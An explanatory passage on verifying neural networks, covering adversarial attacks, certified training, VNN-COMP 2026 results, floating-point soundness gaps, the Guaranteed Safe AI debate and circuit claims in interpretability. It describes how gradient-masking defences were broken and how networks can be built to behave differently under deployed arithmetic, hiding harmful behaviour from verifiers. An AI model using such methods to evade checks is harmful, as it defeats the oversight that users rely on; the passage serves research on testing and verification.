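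*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier by describing each neuron more tightly, using its separate input values instead of only their weighted sum. In the example, ReLU(a − b) is at most 1 − b because a is at most 1. Adding b gives a bound of exactly 1. The triangle cannot express the bound 1 − b because it uses only the difference a − b.

Verifiers can also bound several neurons jointly. This takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz do it only for a few neurons where it seems likely to help. When they added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, Marabou solved 49 percent more queries and took 17 percent less time.

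Mao and colleagues proved that even the best convex bound on a whole layer can be arbitrarily loose. In their example, the possible outputs of two neurons form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 on this set. Any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0. Splitting the input region into enough pieces does lead to exact answers, and the leading verifiers combine some form of splitting with fast linear bounds.

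### Attacks, and defences that only stopped the attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the box and computes which small change to the input would most increase the network's error. It then takes a step in that direction, moves any value that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. A successful attack refutes robustness, but as with any search for a witness, failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

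Several early defences appeared strong because they made the search for adversarial examples fail. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another, cut the success rate of an attack from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner changed the quantity that the attack optimises and succeeded on distilled networks every time, which showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples.

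The same thing happened on a larger scale a year later. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. For example, a defence might round off the input before the network processes it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can get round this by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient. The researchers used methods like this to break six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

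VNN-COMP 2026 included a set of 60 tasks, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that relies on PGD to find violations, found none, while α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, found 45.

### Certified and attacked accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the box. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers report two bounds. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that a verifier has proved robust, so it is a lower bound. Attacked accuracy, or empirical robust accuracy, counts the correctly classified inputs on which an attack failed, so it is an upper bound.

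*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both figures for pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. In each pair, the "teacher" was trained to resist attacks, and the "student" was trained to learn from the teacher while keeping its interval bounds small. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

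| Network | ε | Accuracy without changes | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

For the student at 8/255, the two bounds are only 0.85 points apart, so AutoAttack could have missed a real adversarial example on at most about 85 of the 10,000 test images. At 2/255 the gap is 3.31 points. For the teacher at 8/255, robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 41.99 percent. The lower figure is a rough estimate, because the researchers stopped after the verifier failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.

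The student therefore has higher certified accuracy and the teacher has higher accuracy under attack, but neither measure settles which network is more robust. AutoAttack missed very little on the student, which is some reason to believe its figure for the teacher. But networks trained specifically to resist attacks are the most likely to have adversarial examples that attacks fail to find. Someone who needs a guarantee has to choose the student and accept that it misclassifies many more ordinary images.

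### Training networks that are easy to bound

The teacher and student differ because they were trained to minimise different quantities. Adversarial training, which produced the teacher, attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. The error on an attacked image is a lower bound on the worst error in the box. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on that error, usually one from IBP. This makes the network much easier to verify, but in the table it lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.46 points at 2/255 and 19.86 points at 8/255.

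Surprisingly, training with loose interval bounds gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter linear bounds. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that the tighter bounds change more abruptly as the network's weights change, which makes training harder.

The best recent methods combine attacks and intervals. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) × (error on the attacked image) + α × (interval bound on the error).

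The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst error. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. The choice of α matters a lot, though. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval bound in a similar method of their own, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four methods across a range of such trade-offs. At 8/255, they found only marginal progress since the first IBP method in 2018, which was still among the best for users who care more about ordinary accuracy. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, a network with a specialised design had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, at 40.39 percent.

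Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing a method's settings based on its results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images, the results were always worse. Each certificate remains valid, but the published percentages overstate how often a network will be certifiably robust on new images.

An exact verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for certifiability. For the competition, Kaulen tested six such networks on 10,000 images each. α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. At a perturbation radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 66.04 percent of images for a standard network and ran out of time on another 6.58 percent, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.28 percent, but it may be the more robust of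 the two, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33 percent of images and its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 percent.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives none for a timeout or an "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are correct. On one benchmark, NeuralSAT scored −3,270 points with 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones.

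The competition penalises false alarms and misses equally, unlike the software competition described earlier, which penalises a missed endless run twice as heavily as a false alarm. However, the organisers can detect false alarms much more easily than misses. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If it does, every "safe" answer is wrong, and otherwise its own answer counts as wrong. A mistaken "safe" is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the recorded number of misses is only a lower bound.

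The main track had 3,373 tasks. These are the results of seven of the thirteen tools:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of the tasks, got one wrong and left 208 unanswered. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The "wrong" column includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, and a late bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples contributed to Agate's total.

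SuperSimple's results suggest that proofs are harder to find than attacks. The tool tries PGD and then CROWN-type bounds, without splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 85 percent as many violations as the winner but proved only 27 percent as many properties.

SobolBox uses an inner bound as if it were an outer one. It samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and returns "safe" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the rule. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Its two wrong answers were both on image-generating networks, in tasks where other tools had found violations. The organisers also credited it with nine proofs on these networks, one more than any other tool, because nobody had a counterexample to any of them.

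A larger case of the same problem involves ACT, a tool that answered "safe" on all 200 tasks for two small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The benchmark also excludes every image on which a strong attack succeeded, so its designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

A network's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet they account for 77 of the 208 tasks that α,β-CROWN left unanswered, partly because the benchmark's designers removed the tasks that simple bounds could prove. Large language models use the same basic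 architecture as these transformers, but with billions of parameters.

The benchmark closest to chatbots involves two networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each property covers the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. The box contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations could be false alarms. It can also leave out rewordings that the designers did not generate, and the 418 proofs do not cover those.

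## Sound about the model, wrong about the deployed system

A verifier analyses a mathematical model of a system, such as a formula over the real numbers for a neural network or an equation of motion for a car. It is sound relative to that model if every property it proves holds for all of the model's possible behaviour.

A sound verifier computes an outer bound on the behaviours that its model allows. If the model allows everything the real system can do, the bound covers the real system's behaviours too, and the proof also holds for that system. But if the real system can behave in a way the model doesn't allow, that behaviour may fall outside the bound and may be unsafe. The verifier can therefore miss unsafe behaviour, even though it was designed so that its only errors would be false alarms.

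For example, the earlier guarantee that a car could stop within 50 metres assumed that its brakes would slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared. On ice the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 100 metres. The proof that 50 metres is enough remains correct for the modelled car. A more precise calculation would not expose the problem, because the mistake is in the assumed range of braking strengths.

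### Arithmetic that depends on the order

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls between them, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2⁵³. A computer that works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of terms can change the result, which never happens with real numbers.

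Each neuron in a network adds up many terms. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting interval always contains the exact real-number answer, but it may not contain the answer that the deployed network computes:

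| Order of calculation | Floating-point result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

A verifier that adds the terms in the second order proves that the sum is exactly 1. If the deployed computer adds them in the first order, it returns 0, which is outside the proven range. Switching the verifier to exact arithmetic would not fix this, because exact arithmetic also gives 1.

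*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the outputs of the network computed in real numbers, and practically sound if it bounds the outputs of the deployed network. The paper proves that the first does not imply the second. If a computer might add the terms in any order, some inputs and some order always make interval arithmetic exclude a possible output. The result extends to zonotopes and to linear bounds like CROWN's, because these methods also reduce to interval calculations when a network only adds constants.

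A verifier could get a valid lower bound by adding the numbers in the order that gives the lowest result. However, simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find that order, and finding it is suspected to be NP-hard.

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order in which it added numbers. The altered networks classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 percent in others. One network, run with PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

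The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 images. A set-up passed only if it certified none of the images as robust. All ten failed on the network that responded to precision and on the hardest of the three networks that responded to order. All ten passed on the easiest of the three, and four passed on the middle one. The researchers attribute those four passes to luck, since the theory doesn't guarantee them.

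These networks were made to mislead, so we can't infer from their failures how often certificates are wrong for networks trained in good faith. The hardest network also behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs very little, so the certificates most at risk are those with a margin close to zero. The danger is greater for someone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust, because a supplier who knows the buyer's hardware could hide harmful behaviour from any check of the real-number network.

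One remedy is to keep the deployment environment constant. If the deployed computer always adds in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, interval bounds are practically sound. The certificate then covers only that configuration, and changing the batch size could invalidate it. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known limit.

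Attack search avoids the problem if it runs the deployed implementation. A search that returns "safe" whenever it finds no adversarial example will declare every safe network safe, because there are none to find. Szász and colleagues point out that such a search is therefore complete for the deployed network, though it isn't sound. Every adversarial example it finds works on the deployed system, whereas one found on a copy with different arithmetic may not.

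### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is also a program, and a bug in it can produce a supposed outer bound that leaves out some of the model's own behaviours. Such errors are difficult to detect on hard tasks, where nobody knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a violation. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This precedent is a reason to doubt ACT's perfect score on a similar benchmark in 2026.

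SoundnessBench provides tasks with known answers. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data and planted ten counterexamples in each. Training made each network misclassify the planted points but resist attacks elsewhere. The researchers then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with a long PGD search from 1,000 starting points. They kept the 206 counterexamples that neither attack found.

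The counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy tiny regions. In two networks the researchers examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified point, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

Any verifier that claims to prove one of these 206 tasks is wrong, even if every other tool agrees with it. The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers:

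- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims about two networks that use average pooling, a step that shrinks an image by averaging small patches. Each tool, in one of its modes, "proved" all ten of the planted tasks on these networks.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on two vision transformers and a network that uses the tanh function instead of ReLU. The cause is unknown.

The benchmark exposed no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could run on the vision transformers. None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the 16 networks that used only ReLU with convolutional or fully connected layers. This suggests that a verifier's record on standard networks is weak evidence of how it handles less common components.

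The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that assumed the step from one patch to the next always equals the patch's width. When this was false, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The competition catches errors mainly by comparing tools' answers, so it can miss an error that tools share because they use the same library. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple still used auto_LiRPA.

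For VNN-COMP 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench with 60 tasks on two networks. Five tools proved the same 14 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to another 45, Vibecheck to 39 and PyRAT to 7. One task remained unresolved. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on tasks with confirmed counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty and Vibecheck received none.

Some of these penalties may be for invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. α,β-CROWN's probably was, since it was on the unresolved task, where no other tool had a valid counterexample that could refute a proof. The strong results also make the benchmark a weaker test of soundness, because a task can't test a tool's proofs once the tool has found the planted counterexample.

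### Counterexamples within rounding error

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. But a property can be true under the original constraints and false under these relaxed ones. One tool could then prove the property while another submitted a counterexample, and both could be correct under the rules.

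Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. For a property that requires a positive margin, the possible results are:

| Margin in the organisers' run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Zero or below | The counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof |
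| Above zero, by at most 0.0001 | No penalty, but the counterexample cannot refute a proof |
| More than 0.0001 above zero | The counterexample is invalid and the tool loses points |

The rule makes the results reproducible by treating one floating-point implementation as the truth. Suppose the real-number margin is a billionth above zero, but ONNX Runtime computes it as a billionth below. A verifier that correctly proves the property for the real-number network would then be marked wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases can still depend on numerical details, and call the rule a compromise.

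They also name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of the properties they claim to verify. A separate program could check such a proof, so users would no longer have to trust all of the verifier's code. The proof would still apply only to the verifier's model of the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The same distinction between model and reality is central to a much more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to give AI systems mathematical guarantees about their effects on the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

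1. AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants. They should then meet standards at least as strict, and their developers should have to show that they do.
2. Testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. Testers may overlook serious failures, and their results depend on assumptions such as similarity between test inputs and real ones.
3. A stronger guarantee therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The model should cover every future effect that matters for safety.
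4. It also needs a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would choose the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.
5. A verifier can then show that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier's guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that limit that converges as the computation continues. This is weaker because the estimate could be too low whenever the computation stops.

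Let M be the set of everything the AI system can do in the world model, and U the set of behaviours the specification forbids. The verifier shows that an outer bound on M does not overlap U. For this to rule out real harm, M must itself be an outer bound on what the system can do in the real world, and U must be an outer bound on the behaviours that cause harm. The verifier cannot check either condition by analysing M.

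The definition of guaranteed safe AI reflects the first condition. It includes a world model that is "conservatively overapproximated", but only "if feasible". The main dispute is whether this is feasible.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that the proposal mostly shifts the problem to the world model. Developers would still have to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather they spent that effort identifying threats and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

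His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to make DNA-synthesis machines verify that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. This would require a model of what an arbitrary DNA sequence can do in the human body, but biologists don't yet fully understand even human DNA. A cautious model could treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, but it would block much legitimate research.

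Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They suggest defining harm separately for particular uses, or combining several specifications. Requiring a system to satisfy all of them forbids more behaviours, which covers more real harms but also raises more false alarms. The combination still permits any harm that every specification leaves out. They also suggest assigning probabilities to a range of possible world models or specifications. This can represent known uncertainty, but the resulting limit on risk could be wrong if none of the models describes the real world.

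The paper supports its case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and later engineering theory helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory where the physics is well understood. It is weaker for open-ended harms, because nobody has a comparable theory of how people and institutions respond to an AI system.

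People may also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier road tests misleading. They use this to argue against relying on tests, but the argument applies equally to a proof whose world model assumes that drivers behave as they do now.

Even narrow physical models can leave out important cases, as Teuber and colleagues' aircraft proofs left out intruders that climb or descend. The remedy there is fairly clear, since engineers can add vertical motion to the model and try the proof again. Critics can look for such omissions in a written world model, which is an advantage over an informal assurance. For harms such as manipulation, it is much less clear what a complete model would have to include.

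Hatfield-Dodds also objects to verifying the AI model itself, saying that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that conclusions are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. The evidence from Szász and colleagues doesn't fully support the second claim, because they built their worst cases deliberately. The objection about size is stronger. VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 competition's main track, is far smaller than such a language model, and the properties to be verified for it covered only small changes to individual images.

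However, the proposal does not strictly require a proof about every weight. The guarantee applies to the AI together with its surrounding hardware and software, so much of the proof could be about a smaller component that blocks unsafe actions. That component would still need a world model to identify which actions are unsafe.

Some advocates of verification would instead use AI to write verified software, without building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the first part but doubts that the software could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also considers the restriction unstable, because someone can ask an AI tool which action to take and connect its answers to a robot. He still wants formal verification in a portfolio of safety methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues also describe their own approaches as a portfolio.

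Since 2024, tools for the verifier's part of the proposal have improved, and the 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a more expressive specification language that can describe relationships between several networks or between several runs of the same one. But these specifications still concern the numerical inputs and outputs of networks. To rule out harm to people with them, someone would first have to describe both the harm and the events leading to it in terms of those inputs and outputs.

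## Circuit claims: whether the parts found are all the parts that matter

A verifier can bound what a network does without explaining how the network does it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the parts of a trained network that produce a particular behaviour. They treat the network as a graph, in which the nodes are components such as neurons and the edges carry each component's output to later ones. A circuit is a part of this graph that they claim is responsible for the behaviour.

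If the claim is right, people can study a few dozen components instead of the whole network. But if the circuit leaves out a component that matters, they may overlook what that component does.

Researchers test circuits by intervening on the network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value, such as zero, that should remove the information the output carries. Patching replaces the output with one the same component produced on a different input. A circuit's output is what the network returns when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

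### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a circuit explains a behaviour usually claims that its parts suffice, that each of them is needed, and that nothing else matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the first claim is true but the third is false. A hypothetical network has two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and outputs 1 if either does. C₁ suffices because it still gives the right answer on every input when C₂ is fixed at 0, but the network also uses C₂. A test that removes one subcircuit at a time would suggest that neither is needed, because the other covers for it.

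| Claim | What it would take to establish it | Likely error when testing on samples |
|---|---|---|
| These parts suffice | Agreement between circuit and network on every input | Missing an input where they disagree |
| This part is needed | One input where removing the part changes the output | Missing the part's effect, for example because a backup takes over |
| Nothing else matters | Proof that no other part, alone or in combination, affects the output on any input | Missing a part that matters |

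Sampling can show that a part is needed, because one example is enough. The parts that researchers observe affecting the output form an inner bound on the parts that matter. Showing that no other part matters requires an outer bound, because the other parts must have no effect on any input. Researchers nevertheless usually test this claim on sampled inputs, like the analyst who concluded from three low readings that f never exceeds 0.2.

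Ablation can also cause false alarms, because it can put the network in a state it never enters on its own. If removing a component changes the output, the cause may be the unusual replacement value rather than the loss of the component's information.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has appeared twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

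The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for the whole model. The circuit's average differed from this by 0.46, so it recovered 87 percent of the model's performance. This closeness is called faithfulness, and it tests whether the parts suffice. The test covered only the attention heads. The researchers left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout, and the model could not do the task without the later MLP layers.

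The researchers ablated all the name movers they knew of to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that do not normally copy the name to the output had begun to do so. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

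This discovery led them to a stricter test, completeness. Write F(C) for the average logit difference of the circuit C, and F(M) for that of the whole model M. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit. In the example with two subcircuits, taking C = K = C₁ leaves an empty circuit that cannot do the task and a network that still can, so C₁ is incomplete.

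A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. The researchers tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences. Then they ran a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The earlier differences were small because the searches were weak, just as some defences had looked sound because they were tested against a weak attack. The 3.09 is still a lower bound on the largest difference, since the greedy search did not test every set.

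The faithfulness score would not have revealed the problem. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Yet random sets were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also tested minimality, or whether the circuit needs each of its parts. For every head in the circuit, they found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value.

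Although incomplete, the circuit helped the researchers predict an error. Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, they expected that adding a sentence so that both names were repeated would confuse the model. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence instead used the name that was already repeated, the figure was 0.4 percent. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

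### How the replacement value changes the score

Suppose a circuit contributes 2 to the logit difference and a component outside it contributes h − 5. Across the task's inputs, h varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5. On the input in question h is 5, so the full model's logit difference is 2. The circuit's score is the percentage of this that remains after ablating h:

| Ablation | Value of h | Logit difference | Score |
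|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −150% |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Resampled from one input | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Resampled from another input | 6 | 3 | 150% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Zero ablation gives a very poor score because the rest of the network relies on h being near 5. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference inputs and removes only what varies. Resampling, a form of patching, uses a value that occurs in practice, but the result depends on which input supplies it.

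Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the faithfulness scores of real circuits are also highly sensitive to how the ablation is done. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some methods gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. They list six choices a researcher must make, including the replacement value, which positions in the text to ablate, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or a single connection. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

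Some of these choices change the claim under test. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which affects every later component that reads from them. Researchers can also start from an altered input, patch in the circuit's normal values, and check whether the right answer returns. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored information can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Starting from the normal input and patching everything outside the circuit prevents this.

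The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names. The score of 87 percent therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and it doesn't bound the circuit's score under another method.

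### Credit for an unused pathway

Patching can also make a part of the network look important when the network does not normally use it. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction (a fixed combination of neurons) in a layer instead of whole components.

Suppose a network has three neurons that respond to an input x with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always x, and all of it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals x but has no effect on the output. Changing the second neuron would change the output, but on every input its value is 0.

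Suppose a researcher patches the run with x = 1, where the neurons are (1, 0, 1), from the run with x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction in which the first two neurons rise together. The average of those two neurons is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x had changed to 5. This happens because the patch uses the value of the first neuron, which has no influence on the output, to change the second, which is normally zero. The researcher might conclude that the network carries x to the output along this direction, although only the third neuron does so in normal runs.

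Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in language models, including on the indirect-object task. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

The reply is a reason not to dismiss every direction that fits the definition. But the three-neuron example still shows that a successful patch establishes only that changing the network along some direction can change the output. Finding out whether the network normally uses that direction takes further evidence. In this example, noticing that the second neuron never equals 2 in a normal run would be enough.

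### Different circuits that pass the same test

A circuit can match the network on every possible input and still not be the only one that does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

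A circuit works if its components combine to give x₂ on all four inputs. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a working circuit can be minimal:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any selection of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
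| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because it doesn't need v₆. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of those five components changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ passes every test that removes one component at a time, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel each other out.

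The last two circuits in the table share no components. One researcher might find v₁ and report that the network copies x₂. Another might find v₂ and v₄ and report that it computes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then cancels x₁. Both circuits suffice and neither contains a superfluous part, but both researchers would be wrong to add that no other components matter. Three other pairs work equally well, so the network has five subset-minimal circuits.

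This also happens in trained networks. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues enumerated possible explanations of small networks that compute logical functions, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two teams studying the same model on the same algorithmic task gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations. They propose also judging explanations by standards such as simplicity and success on new data, and they consider proofs of the kind described next promising.

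### Worst-case ablation

A sound test of an explanation has to assume the worst values that the unexplained parts could take, rather than convenient replacements. In the earlier example, where h could be anything from 4 to 6, the worst value is h = 4, which gives a score of 50 percent. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this method pessimal ablation and uses it to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy.

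The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next one down, and copies what it attends to. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run every model on all of them. The average accuracy was 0.9992.

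They then tried to prove that the accuracy is high with much less computation, using what they understood about the models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude error bound on one pathway | 2 million | 0.000003 |

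The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers because, for these transformers, correct answers on such inputs guarantee correct answers on related inputs with four different numbers. The sub-cubic proofs save more time by grouping all the numbers well below the largest one and using a worst-case assumption for the whole group.

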